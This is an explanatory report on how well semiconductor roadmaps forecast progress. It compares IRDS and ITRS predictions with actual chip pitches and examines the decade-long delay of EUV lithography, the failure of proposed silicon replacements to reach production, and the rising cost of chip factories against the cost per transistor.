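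According to the IRDS website, the ITRS ended because its working groups had begun to cover complete systems, communications and devices that don't use silicon transistors, so they looked for a scientific organisation that covered those fields too. IEEE took over sponsorship in May 2016, and the first full IRDS edition is dated 2017.

### The IRDS against today's chips

The area of a logic circuit is roughly its gate pitch times its metal pitch times its height in wiring tracks. Multiplying the two pitches therefore gives a simple measure of density that doesn't depend on node names, and a smaller product means a denser chip.

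| | Gate pitch (nm) | Metal pitch (nm) | Product (nm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 IRDS, forecast for 2021 | 42 | 24 | 1,008 |
| TSMC 5 nm, best available in 2021 | 51 | 28 | 1,428 |
| 2021 IRDS, forecast for 2025 | 45 | 20 | 900 |
| Typical 2 nm-class process, 2025 | 48 | 22 | 1,056 |

The 2017 forecast was 42% too optimistic four years ahead, and even the pitches of 2025 didn't quite match its figures for 2021. The 2021 forecast was off by only 17% over the same horizon, and it had the date of the "2 nm" generation right. A white paper written before the first edition was much further off. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the white paper's engineers expected conventional scaling to end in about 2024, with the gate pitch levelling off at 24 nm. The pitch has almost stopped shrinking, but at twice that size.

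Manufacturers have found other ways to pack circuits more tightly, such as using fewer wiring tracks or moving the power supply to the back of the chip. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* reports that TechInsights, another teardown company, puts the densest logic in a 2 nm process at about 313 million transistors per square millimetre. Whole chips are much less dense because they also contain memory and input-output circuits. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on predictions made in 2021, finds that TSMC's 3 nm generation raised the density of the densest chips by only about 35%. One reason is that the on-chip memory cell in the main version of the process was no smaller than at 5 nm.

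TSMC's 2 nm process increases density by another factor of 1.15, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). Together, the two steps increase density about 1.55 times between 2020 and 2025, a doubling time of eight years. The goal in the last ITRS implied an increase of 3.2 to 5.7 times over five years.

The latest edition listed by the IRDS is the 2025 Update. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that the projected date for an 8 nm half-pitch has slipped from 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm a year later. The IRDS attributes the delay partly to new layouts and advanced packaging, which reduce the need for finer wiring. In the IRDS's *Lithography* (2020), the logic half-pitch for 2028 was already one of the few line widths not marked as having a known manufacturing solution. For the longer term, the IRDS's *Lithography* (2023)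 projects a switch from shrinking devices to stacking them.

### Why size was easier to forecast than speed

Spread over the 15 years from 2001 to 2016, the ITRS error was about 1% a year for half-pitch, 1% to 4% for density, 5% for gate length and 14% for clock speed. The forecasts were less accurate the more they depended on how a transistor behaves electrically. A finer half-pitch mostly required better printing, which equipment makers could work on years ahead towards a shared date. A faster clock also required lower voltages and less leakage, which no supplier could deliver as equipment.

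That advantage has shrunk since about 2015. Manufacturers now get much of their density from rearranging circuits, so a pitch forecast is a weaker guide to how many transistors will fit. Pitches have also become harder to forecast, because each further reduction depends on lithography that is difficult and expensive to develop.

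## Why did EUV lithography arrive a decade late?

EUV lithography prints chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Manufacturers now use it for the layers with the finest patterns in their most advanced chips. In 2003 Intel planned to have it in mass production by 2009, but the first products made with it did not go on sale until 2019. Most of the chips that were supposed to need EUV were made without it.

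### Why wavelength matters and how the machine works

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a shrunken image of a circuit pattern from a plate called a mask onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive film. Fine patterns spread light over wide angles, and the detail disappears if the lens can't collect that light. The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print in one exposure is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses onto the wafer. The factor k depends on the mask, the photoresist and the lighting. It can't go below 0.25 for dense lines, and factories get it down to about 0.28 at best.

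| Light | NA | Smallest half-pitch at k = 0.28 (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 193 nm, in air | 0.93 | 58 |
| 157 nm, in air | 0.93 | 47 |
| 193 nm, in water | 1.35 | 40 |
| 13.5 nm (EUV) | 0.33 | 11 |
| 13.5 nm (high-NA EUV) | 0.55 | 7 |

EUV scanners don't quite reach a k of 0.28, so their practical limits are about 13 and 8 nm.

EUV light is hard to make. The machine fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second across a vacuum chamber. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that emits EUV. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading Chipmakers Eye EUV Lithography to Save Moore’s Law*, adding the weak pulse raised the share of laser energy converted to EUV from about 1% to 5%. A curved mirror collects the light, while hydrogen flows over its surface to keep the tin off.

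The light is also hard to steer. Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has 40 pairs of silicon and molybdenum layers, whose weak reflections add up to about 70% of the incoming light. Ten such mirrors in a row reflect only 2.8% of it, according to Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* (2013). The mask also has to be a mirror, and it absorbs still more.

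### The receding date

A consortium of chip makers and US government laboratories unveiled a full-scale prototype in April 2001. Anderson, in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography prototype unveiled*, reported that factories would be using EUV by 2005. Intel's announcement, *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-Making Machine* (2001), added that processors made this way would reach 10 GHz in 2005 or 2006. Intel was wrong about both the machine and the clock speed. By February 2003, it had moved its planned mass production with EUV to its 32 nm process, due in 2009 (Halfhill, *Intel Gets Extreme in 2009*, 2003). It still gave that date 18 months later (Intel, 2004).

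SemiWiki lists the industry's forecasts from 2003, 2005 and 2006. Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, had collected them for a talk. The later dates in the table come from the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries (2010) and from two articles quoting other companies' plans: Nanowerk's *The long and tortuous path of EUV lithography to full production* (2014) and IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening*. ASML is the Dutch company that makes the scanners.

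| Forecast made | Forecaster | Volume production expected | Years ahead | Slip against 2019 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | EUV consortium | 2005 | 4 | 14 |
| 2003 | Intel, for its 32 nm process | 2009 | 6 | 10 |
| 2003 | Industry forecast | 2009 | 6 | 10 |
| 2005 | Industry forecast | 2011 | 6 | 8 |
| 2006 | Industry forecast | 2013 | 7 | 6 |
| 2010 | GlobalFoundries | 2014–15 | 4–5 | 4–5 |
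| 2014 | ASML | 2016 | 2 | 3 |
| 2016 | ASML | 2018 | 2 | 1 |
| 2016 | TSMC, for its 5 nm process | 2020 | 4 | −1 |

From 2003 to 2006, the expected date for EUV stayed six or seven years away. It then came closer, but forecasters underestimated the wait by about half throughout. In 2005 they expected six years and it took 14, in 2010 they expected four or five and it took nine, and in 2014 they expected two and it took five. TSMC made the first accurate forecast. Its 5 nm process went into production with EUV in 2020, as forecast, a year after it introduced EUV on a version of its 7 nm process.

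Many of these dates reflected when the industry expected to need EUV. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) reports that in the mid-1990s the industry's roadmap called for a new kind of lithography by 2005 because Moore's law would otherwise stall. The AMD announcement *AMD, Partners Produce Test Chip Using EUV Lithography* (2008) states that EUV had to be ready before 2016, the roadmap's date for a 22 nm half-pitch. Planners assigned EUV to the first generation that existing optics seemed unable to print. When those optics proved able to print it, planners moved EUV to a later generation. The planned generation was 65 nm in the late 1990s, 32 nm by 2003, and 10 nm a few years later.

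The people who expected EUV to fail were wrong too. VerWey quotes a keynote speaker who predicted in 2005 that "No one will ever print a wafer for profit with EUV." The writer at SemiWiki still predicted in about 2014 that it would never work economically. Jos Benschop, who started ASML's EUV programme in 1997, had once forecast volume production for 2006. Hofman (2022) recounts in *Making EUV* that in 2019 Benschop held up a Samsung phone containing an EUV-made chip and admitted he had been 13 years out.

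### Too little light

The main technical cause of the delay was the light source. ASML's target for mass production was 250 watts of EUV entering the scanner, enough to expose about 125 wafers an hour. In September 2008, ASML (2008) announced that a prototype source had reached 100 watts of "burst power" on schedule, but it held that power only briefly. In 2011, Cymer, ASML's main supplier, could run its source steadily at only 11 watts, enough to expose at most seven wafers an hour.

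ASML at one point expected its EUV light source to reach 250 watts in 2013. That year Cymer reported 55 watts in a demonstration. In April 2014 Nanowerk reported that the machines in use ran at 10 to 15 watts, while volume production needed at least 100 to 125. ASML reached 200 watts in early 2016 and 250 in 2017.

EUV sources had to become more efficient as well as use bigger lasers. According to Laser Focus World, the 11-watt source used a 15-kilowatt laser, and Cymer's plan for 250 watts called for a 43-kilowatt one. That is three times the laser power for 23 times the EUV power, so the remaining factor of eight had to come from converting and collecting the light more efficiently. Physicists still had to work out how to do that, and the forecasters had no record of past improvement to extrapolate from.

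The wattage mattered because a scanner costs the same however many wafers it exposes. IEEE Spectrum reported in 2016 that an EUV scanner cost more than twice as much as one using 193 nm light and would run about half as fast even at 125 wafers an hour. The scanner cost per exposure would therefore be at least four times as high. VerWey cites an ASML estimate that nine EUV exposures do the work of 34 193 nm exposures in a 7 nm chip. At four times the cost, nine EUV exposures cost as much as 36 of the older ones, so on scanner costs alone EUV roughly broke even at 250 watts. It also saved many coating and etching steps. At seven wafers an hour, the scanner cost per exposure would have been more than 70 times that of the older light, and EUV could not have competed.

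Poor reliability also raised costs. In 2016 the EUV scanners in chip makers' factories were available 70% to 80% of the time, while manufacturers aimed for 95% with their 193 nm machines.

### Masks and resists

The masks also caused trouble. On an older mask, a transparent film called a pellicle keeps dust far enough from the pattern to be out of focus. EUV would quickly destroy such a film, so ASML planned to do without one. Chip makers objected because a single particle on the mask can ruin every chip on every wafer. Since the mask is a mirror, light crosses the pellicle twice, and a film that lets through 90% each time leaves 81% of the light. The mask itself has about 80 layers, and in 2013 the lithography consultant Chris Mack told Laser Focus World that the industry couldn't even detect all the defects likely to do harm.

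An EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so a photoresist receives a fourteenth as many photons from the same dose of energy. Random variation in where they land then causes rough lines or missing holes. A larger dose reduces the variation but takes longer to deliver, which made the weak light source a bigger problem. In *EUV lithography*, a 2006 review from the industry research consortium SEMATECH, Kemp and Wurm concluded that the source, mask, optics and resist all needed significant work before they could support production.

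### How chips kept shrinking

The planned next step after 193 nm lithography was 157 nm light, not EUV. In a 2003 article, Halfhill expected it in 2005. Other forecasters said 2007 and then 2009, according to SemiWiki, but nobody ever mass-produced chips with it. Immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, replaced it. Water has a refractive index of 1.44 for 193 nm light, so the wavelength shortens to 134 nm inside it. That is shorter than 157 nm, and chipmakers could keep the existing lasers and lens materials. By early 2008, AMD was describing immersion as the most advanced lithography in high-volume production.

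Immersion lithography can print lines at a pitch of about 80 nm in one exposure. For finer patterns, manufacturers turned to multiple patterning, which divides a dense pattern among several steps. To make closely spaced holes, for example, a factory prints every second hole, then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the rest. SemiWiki puts the practical limit for two exposures at a pitch of about 50 nm. GlobalFoundries used three exposures for some layers of its 14 nm chips and planned to use four at 7 nm.

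These techniques kept the chips close to schedule. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel fellow gunshy about EUV future* reports that Intel was about to release its first 32 nm chips in 2009, the year it had planned, although EUV was nowhere near ready. AMD's warning about the 22 nm half-pitch also proved wrong, since TSMC reached it without EUV only a year after the roadmap's date. A late component need not delay a product if engineers can find a substitute. Forecasts of density in these years were more accurate than forecasts of EUV because engineers had more than one way to increase density.

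The substitute, immersion lithography with multiple patterning, was expensive. Each extra patterning step requires another mask and another pass through the coating tools, scanner and etching tools, and adds a chance of misalignment. Kurt Ronse of imec, quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *EUV*, called the method "extremely expensive, extremely slow, and hard to justify economically." A forecast of cost per transistor could therefore fail even when the density forecast it was based on came true.

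Multiple patterning with the older light had limits as a substitute for EUV. Intel relied on it for its 10 nm process, which came years late. Techzine's *ASML expects first High NA EUV based chips within a few months* (2026) describes the decision to stay with the older light as a mistake that lost Intel customers, while TSMC used EUV to get ahead. The older optics may also have prolonged EUV's delay. VerWey finds that their success in the early 2000s made EUV research less urgent, so not all of the delay was due to technical difficulty.

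### High-NA EUV

*Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Is* (Hogan, 2019) reports an imec engineer's warning that within a few years the tightest wiring would require multiple patterning even with EUV, meaning several exposures. High-NA EUV is meant to avoid that by raising the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55 at the same wavelength, which cuts the smallest printable half-pitch by 40%.

The forecasts for high-NA have been much better, probably because it could reuse the light source that had taken so long to develop. In March 2022 ASML expected to ship the first machines at the end of 2023 and to see them in volume production in 2025. Intel and ASML finished installing the first commercial one in Oregon in 2024. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was selling laptop processors with some layers printed on high-NA machines (*High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume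 Logic product*, 2026). That is about a year late. The delay would be longer by the ITRS definition, because no second company had followed by early December 2026.

Intel could have made these processors without high-NA, because it also qualified the same layers on ordinary EUV scanners, which need multiple steps to make them (Cutress, 2026, *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*). Other chip makers can also use ordinary scanners, so they can wait until high-NA machines are worth their price. Ten of the machines were running at four customers in September 2026, and Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that cost now matters more to adoption than optical performance.

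TSMC played down the near-term value of high-NA EUV for years before committing in September to use it in volume from 2030 (van Gerven 2026, *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*). Samsung plans to use it for memory chips in 2028 but not for logic until 2030 or later. *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen 2026) attributes the caution in logic more to doubts about financial returns than to doubts about yield. SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, installed a machine in 2025 and is also aiming for 2028, according to Park and Hwang (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24.

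High-NA optics print only half the area of an ordinary EUV scanner in each exposure, so manufacturers of very large chips, including many AI processors, may have to stitch two exposures together. ASML (2026) and TSMC want to solve this by moving from 6-inch to 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Production is seven years away, as EUV production was supposed to be when forecast in 2006, but manufacturers can use high-NA with the existing masks in the meantime.

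## Why have the devices meant to replace silicon transistors not done so?

Unlike EUV, which came a decade late but is now in use, the devices that were supposed to replace the silicon transistor by about 2020 haven't arrived. Researchers have proposed dozens, including carbon nanotubes, tunnel transistors, nanomagnets and single molecules. Many of them work in the laboratory, but commercial processors still use CMOS, the silicon transistor technology they used in 2001. Forecasts about these devices matter beyond the chip industry because long-range models of AI, including Bio Anchors, assume that new technologies will help keep making computing cheaper.

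### The 60-millivolt limit

A transistor is off when an energy barrier blocks electrons from entering its channel. A gate voltage V lowers the barrier by at most qV, where q is the electron's charge, and lets electrons through. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, and the share able to clear a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Changing the current tenfold therefore requires changing the gate voltage by at least (kT/q) × ln 10. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so the minimum is about 60 millivolts.

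A transistor that must carry 100,000 times as much current when on as when off needs at least 300 millivolts, or 60 for each factor of ten, and more to switch quickly. Processors run at roughly 700 millivolts. A switch that needed only 30 millivolts per factor of ten could reach the same ratio with 150 millivolts. Switching energy is proportional to V², so halving the supply voltage would cut it by three quarters.

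In 2005 US chip companies set up the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to find a way around this. Its slides list two options: a switch with a lower-energy mechanism that works at room temperature, or a system that either operates out of equilibrium or recovers some of the energy it uses.

Tunnel transistors are the most direct attempt to make current rise more steeply with gate voltage. Their electrons pass through a thin barrier instead of over it, from filled energy states on one side into empty states on the other. The starting side has no states for the most energetic electrons, which cause the leakage in an ordinary transistor. The gate shifts the two sets of states until they overlap, and the current can then rise more than tenfold for each 60 millivolts.

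Spin devices store a bit as the direction of a tiny magnet, so they don't need a barrier to hold back a current. The magnet also keeps its state with the power off if flipping it takes more than about 60 kT of energy.

Unlike those devices, a standard nanotube transistor is still subject to the 60-millivolt limit. Its channel is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, often only 1 or 2 nm across, so the gate keeps control of the current even when the channel is very short. Electrons also pass through with little scattering. A nanotube transistor could therefore carry the same current as a silicon one at a somewhat lower voltage.

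### The forecasts and their dates

The ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, & Structures* (2001) forecast that CMOS scaling would probably end by 2016, when channels would be 9 nm long. It expected magnetic memory (MRAM) and phase-change memory, which stores bits by melting and recrystallising a material, to arrive in about 2004, and molecular memory after 2010. It gave no dates for new logic switches and stressed that listing an idea did not mean endorsing it. However, it classed the single-molecule transistor as demonstrated, based partly on a paper by the Bell Labs physicist Jan Hendrik Schön. *Science* retracted that paper in 2002, after an investigation found that Schön had fabricated data.

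Two years later, the ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2003) stated that none of the new technologies had "a real possibility of replacing silicon CMOS", and that from about 2019 chips would combine various new devices with silicon. It estimated that in 2016 superconducting logic would switch up to 30 times as fast as CMOS, but that its cheapest gates would cost 100 million times as much. Molecular logic would use a four-hundredth of the energy of CMOS but take at least 300 times as long per cycle.

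The working group later became more hopeful. The ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices* (2011) listed carbon electronics and two memory technologies as likely to be ready for manufacture in five to ten years. The 2013 edition repeated "five to ten years" for carbon, which pushed the expected dates back by two years.

*Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* (Bernstein, Cavin and colleagues, 2010) reports that the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative aimed to demonstrate devices that could replace the CMOS transistor as a logic switch "in the 2020 timeframe". Missing a research goal like this is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than missing a product date. According to NIST, the US standards agency that helped fund the initiative, the second phase broadened the search from the "next logic switch" to new circuit designs and devices that combine logic with memory.

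In 2014, IBM aimed to have nanotube transistors by 2020 because the ITRS expected the "5 nm" node in 2019, according to eeNews Europe's *IBM pledges nanotube transistor by 2020 or bust*. In IBM's simulations, the nanotube transistors ran five times as fast as silicon. Fierce Network quotes the project's head, Wilfried Haensch, as saying that silicon would reach its limit at 5 nm and "there really is nothing else".

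Hewlett-Packard's memristor is a memory cell whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through it. In August 2010 the company agreed to develop it with the memory maker Hynix, now SK hynix (LaPedus (2010), in *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor*). Silicon UK's *HP, Hynix To Manufacture Memristors* put a product about three years away. In October 2011 HP's Stan Williams still expected a replacement for flash memory in summer 2013, according to eeNews Europe's *HP, Hynix delay memristor debut*. In 2012 he pushed the date back to 2014 at the earliest, and in June 2013 SK hynix pushed it back to 2015 (De Maesschalck (2013), in *SK Hynix delays ReRAM production to 2015*). A spokesman said that HP had never committed to a product roadmap, as MacSurfer's *HP Memristors Will Reinvent Computer Memory 'by 2014'* reports.

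In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil expected flat silicon chips to reach their limits before 2020 and three-dimensional molecular computing to replace them.

| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | ITRS | MRAM, about 2004 | On sale in 2006 | 2 |
| 2001 | ITRS | Phase-change memory, about 2004 | On sale in about 2008 | 4 |
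| 2001 | ITRS | Molecular memory, after 2010 | None in production | No firm date |
| 2005 | Nanoelectronics Research Initiative | New logic switch, about 2020 | No replacement | At least 6 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | 3D molecular computing, about 2020 | None | At least 6 |
| 2010 | HP | Memristor memory, 2013 | HP never sold any | At least 13 |
| 2011 | ITRS | Carbon electronics, 2016–21 | No mass-produced logic | At least 5 |
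| 2011 | ITRS | Spin-torque MRAM, 2016–21 | In mass-produced chips by 2019 | 0 |
| 2011 | ITRS | Resistive memory, 2016–21 | In microcontrollers from 2013 | Early |
| 2014 | IBM | Nanotube transistors, 2020 | None on sale | At least 6 |

The memory forecasts did much better than the logic ones. A new memory can use a standard interface, so the rest of the computer doesn't have to change, and it can start in a small market. Panasonic began selling microcontrollers with a small amount of resistive memory, which belongs to the same broad family as HP's memristor, in the year HP had promised its own product. Neither resistive memory nor MRAM has displaced flash or DRAM. Intel sold Optane, a memory generally believed to use phase-change materials, for large computers from 2017 but gave up on it in 2022. The forecasters predicted fairly well when these memories would work but were much too hopeful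 about how widely people would use them.

### How much better would the new switches be?

Developers of new devices tended to choose their own assumptions, which made their claims hard to compare. Two Intel researchers, Nikonov and Young, applied the same assumptions to 13 proposed devices and two versions of CMOS in *Overview of Beyond-CMOS Devices and A Uniform Methodology for Their Benchmarking* (2013). They used the dimensions that the ITRS forecast for 2018, calculated the time and energy each device would need to switch, and added the contribution of the wiring. They then used these figures to model three circuits: an inverter driving four others, a two-input logic gate and a 32-bit adder. They published their equations and code so that others could change the inputs.

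The table gives their results for one addition on the 32-bit adder. A picosecond (ps) is a trillionth of a second, and a femtojoule (fJ) is 10^-15 joules. The last column gives the number of additions per second from the same chip area, relative to high-performance CMOS, with each circuit's power limited to 10 watts per square centimetre.

| Device | Delay (ps) | Energy (fJ) | Throughput under the power limit |
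|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance CMOS | 84 | 2.48 | 1 |
| CMOS at 0.3 volts | 31,331 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Tunnel transistor, two materials | 138 | 0.59 | 2.1 |
| Tunnel transistor, one material | 1,378 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| BiSFET (two graphene layers) | 508 | 3.00 | 0.5 |
| Spin-wave device | 12,084 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| All-spin logic | 26,261 | 20.78 | 0.1 |

The second row shows the effect of the 60-millivolt limit. Running CMOS at 0.3 volts cuts the energy to a sixth but makes the adder 370 times slower. The best tunnel transistor avoids most of that slowdown, using a quarter of the energy of high-performance CMOS and taking 1.6 times as long. It was the only device to clearly beat CMOS under the power limit. The spin-wave device matched CMOS despite being 144 times slower, because its adder takes up a thirtieth of the area.

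A twofold improvement is a small gain for replacing an entire technology, and Nikonov and Young did not expect their figures to be accurate to better than a factor of two. They also assumed that every device would work as intended. The BiSFET depends on electrons and holes in two graphene layers pairing up and condensing into a single quantum state. Its inventors thought this would happen above room temperature, but later calculations put the required temperature far below 1 kelvin. The ITRS's *Beyond CMOS* (2015) dropped the device, citing limited progress.

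The benchmark was somewhat unfair to the new devices because it ignored the power that CMOS leaks while idle and the ability of magnets to retain their state without power. *Benchmarking of Beyond-CMOS Exploratory Devices for Logic Integrated Circuits* (Nikonov and Young, 2015) added standby power, memory circuits, a full arithmetic unit and several new devices. Tunnel transistors remained the leading low-power option. Ferroelectric transistors, which use a material that holds an electric polarisation, looked attractive because they switch faster. Magnets took less energy to switch with a voltage than with a current, but they were still slow. By 2017, *Beyond-CMOS Non-Boolean Logic Benchmarking* (Pan and Naeemi) had concluded that new devices had difficulty competing in ordinary logic, and tested them in circuits modelled on neural networks instead.

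### Why the forecasts missed

Forecasters based many of the dates for silicon's replacements on when they expected silicon to fail, just as they had based EUV's dates on when they expected older lithography to fail. The clearest example is IBM's 2020 target for nanotubes. TSMC did start making "5 nm" chips that year, but with silicon FinFETs, whose gates were about three times as long as the name suggests. Scaling also continued after 2016, although the 2001 roadmap had expected it to end by then. Because silicon didn't fail as expected, there was no urgent need to justify an expensive switch to nanotubes.

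A replacement also has to work as part of a complete circuit. *Benchmarking Beyond CMOS Devices* (Verkest, 2011), a set of slides from imec, lists what CMOS already offers. Each transistor restores a weakened signal, can drive anything from one to a million others, connects through more than ten layers of wiring and costs less than a billionth of a dollar. According to the 2015 ITRS, a new logic technology would also need compatible memory and wiring, and perhaps a new system architecture. Connecting magnetic logic to ordinary electronics requires extra devices to convert between magnetisation and voltage, and these take time and energy.

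Carbon nanotubes show how hard the yield problem is. Delft University of Technology and IBM made the first nanotube transistors in 1998, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How We’ll Put a Carbon Nanotube Computer in Your Hand*. About a third of nanotubes come out metallic and can't be switched off. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing After Carbon Nanotube FETs* gives the example of a chip with a billion transistors, each containing three tubes. Even if 99.99% of the tubes were semiconducting, 300,000 would be metallic. Manufacturers also have to put each tube in the right place, since a stray one can short-circuit a gate. In 2012 IBM announced that it had placed and tested more than 10,000 nanotube transistors on one chip. It later showed that very small electrical contacts worked well, but ECS's *Developing Carbon Nanotube Transistors* reports that sorting and placing the tubes remained unsolved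 problems.

Tunnel transistors had a different weakness. Nikonov and Young's figures came from simulations of nearly ideal devices, but real devices have defects that give electrons other ways across. As a result, the current seldom rises as steeply as it should, and when it does, it is usually too small to drive a fast circuit. The best design in the benchmark also needs indium arsenide and gallium antimonide, which are hard to grow on silicon without defects.

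In 2012 Williams said that any chip factory could make memristors immediately and that the difficulty was investment and market readiness, according to TechSpot's *HP pushing back memristor technology debut until at least 2014*. He probably understated the technical problems, given how long resistive memory has stayed in small markets. But flash memory, which the memristor was meant to replace, was also improving quickly as manufacturers began stacking cells in layers.

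Silicon's steady improvement used to be the strongest argument against new devices. When density doubled every two years, a device with a twofold advantage lost it by arriving one generation late. Density now takes about eight years to double, so a new device has longer to catch up, but the problems of yield, wiring and design tools are as hard as before.

### What silicon absorbed

Ideas for changing the silicon transistor did far better than ideas for replacing it. *Beyond the conventional transistor* (Wong, 2002) examined four ways to extend CMOS: high-k insulators, metal gates, strained silicon and transistors with a gate on two sides. Intel's products used all four by 2012, the last in the form of the FinFET. The paper's example of a more radical option was the nanotube.

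Light is also used in computing hardware, mainly to move data. The 2003 ITRS projected that optical logic would use about 250,000 times as much energy per operation as CMOS, and identified combining optical components with silicon chips as the near-term opportunity. Optical fibres now connect racks of AI processors in data centres, which helps the processors work together but doesn't make transistors cheaper. In March 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical components in the same package as the switch chip, which shortens the electrical path and saves power.

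### Which candidates still have a date?

IBM's target date for nanotube chips passed without a product, and no large chip maker has set a new one. The most complex nanotube processor of 2019, from MIT, had about 14,000 transistors, half as many as Intel's 8086 of 1978. Some researchers now add nanotubes to silicon instead of trying to replace silicon. StatNano (2023) describes a Chinese machine-learning chip with layers of nanotube transistors, silicon and resistive memory, similar to the mixture the ITRS predicted in 2003.

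Two-dimensional materials, which are only a few atoms thick, are stronger candidates for the roadmap because they would replace the silicon in the channel but leave the rest of the transistor much the same. In 2025 a team at Fudan University reported a 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made from one such material, molybdenum disulfide. An earlier imec roadmap put atom-thin channels in its last generation, around 2036. *Correction* (Tian, 2025) notes that the IRDS still bases its "1 nm" node on stacked silicon transistors.

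Engineers have built working optical AI processors, including one that the American company Lightmatter described in 2025. These processors are well suited to the multiplications in a neural network but still depend on electronics for memory and control. Lightmatter's main business is now optical links between chips.

Of the proposed replacements, superconducting logic has the nearest target date. In June 2025 the American start-up Snowcap Compute said it would make its first basic chip by the end of 2026, with complete systems to follow. Its board chairman is Patrick Gelsinger, the former Intel executive who warned about power density in 2001. Superconducting logic needs cooling to a few degrees above absolute zero, and its circuits are still small. A 2021 processor from Yokohama National University had about 20,000 switching junctions and handled four bits at a time.

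## Do rising factory costs slow the fall in the price of computing?

No replacement for silicon is in production, so the price of computing still depends on silicon chip factories, which keep getting more expensive. Rock's law, which Gordon Moore attributed to Intel board member Arthur Rock (Conversable Economist, 2025), holds that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years. At that rate, factories would eventually become unaffordable and computing would stop getting cheaper. But since 1995 factory costs have grown only about half as fast as the law implies, and an expensive factory can still make cheap transistors if it makes enough of them.

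### Rock's law against real factories

A chip factory cost around $4 million in about 1970, according to an article reposted on SemiWiki. Moore's *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995) put the cost of plants then under construction at more than $2 billion. Costs had therefore doubled every 2.8 years, faster than the four years in Rock's law. The last column of the table applies Rock's law, starting from Moore's $2 billion.

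| Year | Factory | Cost | Cost under Rock's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Plants under construction | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2005 | Intel's Fab 32 | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| 2020 | TSMC's Fab 18 | $17 billion | $152 billion |
| 2025 | TSMC's Arizona site, average per factory | At most $27.5 billion | $362 billion |

The cost of a leading factory has doubled about every eight years since 1995. The Intel figure comes from Kiel University's *Costs of Chip Production*, and the Fab 18 figure from a chip industry employee's comment under Matthew Barnett's post *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. The upper limit in the last row is based on TSMC's March 2025 announcement of a total of $165 billion for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre in Arizona. The SemiWiki article gives projected costs of $15 billion each for two Intel factories in Arizona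 and $25 billion for Samsung's in Texas.

Much of that increase paid for extra output. Moore's $2 billion plant would process about 5,000 200 mm wafers a week. Enough such plants to match the silicon area of 50,000 300 mm wafers a month would have cost about $10 billion. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that this capacity cost $16 billion for TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020. The cost of capacity rose by about half in 25 years, less than US consumer prices did. Bajarin's estimate for 2 nm is $28–30 billion, about 80% more after only five years. Manufacturers could reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment at the last major transition, but gate-all-around transistors and power wiring on the back of the chip make much of that equipment obsolete.

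Past forecasts of factory cost have a mixed record. Moore expected work on a $3 billion plant to begin by 1998, but Intel's new plant still cost that much in 2005. He also thought that money would soon limit the pace of technical progress. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018) documents that chip makers instead sped up from the mid-1990s, introducing a new generation every two years rather than every three. In 2013 the McKinsey consultants Bauer, Veira and Weig correctly predicted in *Moore's law* that factories for processes below 20 nm would cost $10 billion or more.

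Forecasters underestimated the price of EUV machines. Laser Focus World's *Moore's Law thrives* (2003) reported that the industry expected one to cost $50 million. ASML's 2021 sales averaged about €150 million per EUV machine and €61 million per machine of the older kind. The newer high-NA machines cost around €350 million. Moore bought lithography machines for about $12,000 in 1968. The analyst Hutcheson recalls in *Design Costs too high?* that people in the 1970s worried when the cost of a whole factory approached $10 million, which is less than many single tools cost today.

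### From factory cost to transistor cost

The cost of making a transistor is the cost of a processed wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (chips per wafer × share that work × transistors per chip)

Nvidia's B200, for example, is an AI chip that began shipping in volume in 2025. It contains two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 800 mm² each, made on a refined version of TSMC's 5 nm process. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of the dies work. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 dies, so around 38 work. Each has 104 billion transistors, so a wafer yields just under 4 trillion usable transistors at about $4.30 per billion. If only 40% of the dies worked, the cost would be $6.40 per billion, and at 70% it would be $3.65.

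The 2001 ITRS forecast for desktop processors works out to $5.90 per billion transistors in 2016. At the same rate of decline, the cost would have fallen to about $0.27 by 2025. Desktop processors and large AI chips are not strictly comparable, but that doesn't explain the 16-fold gap between this figure and the cost of a large AI chip.

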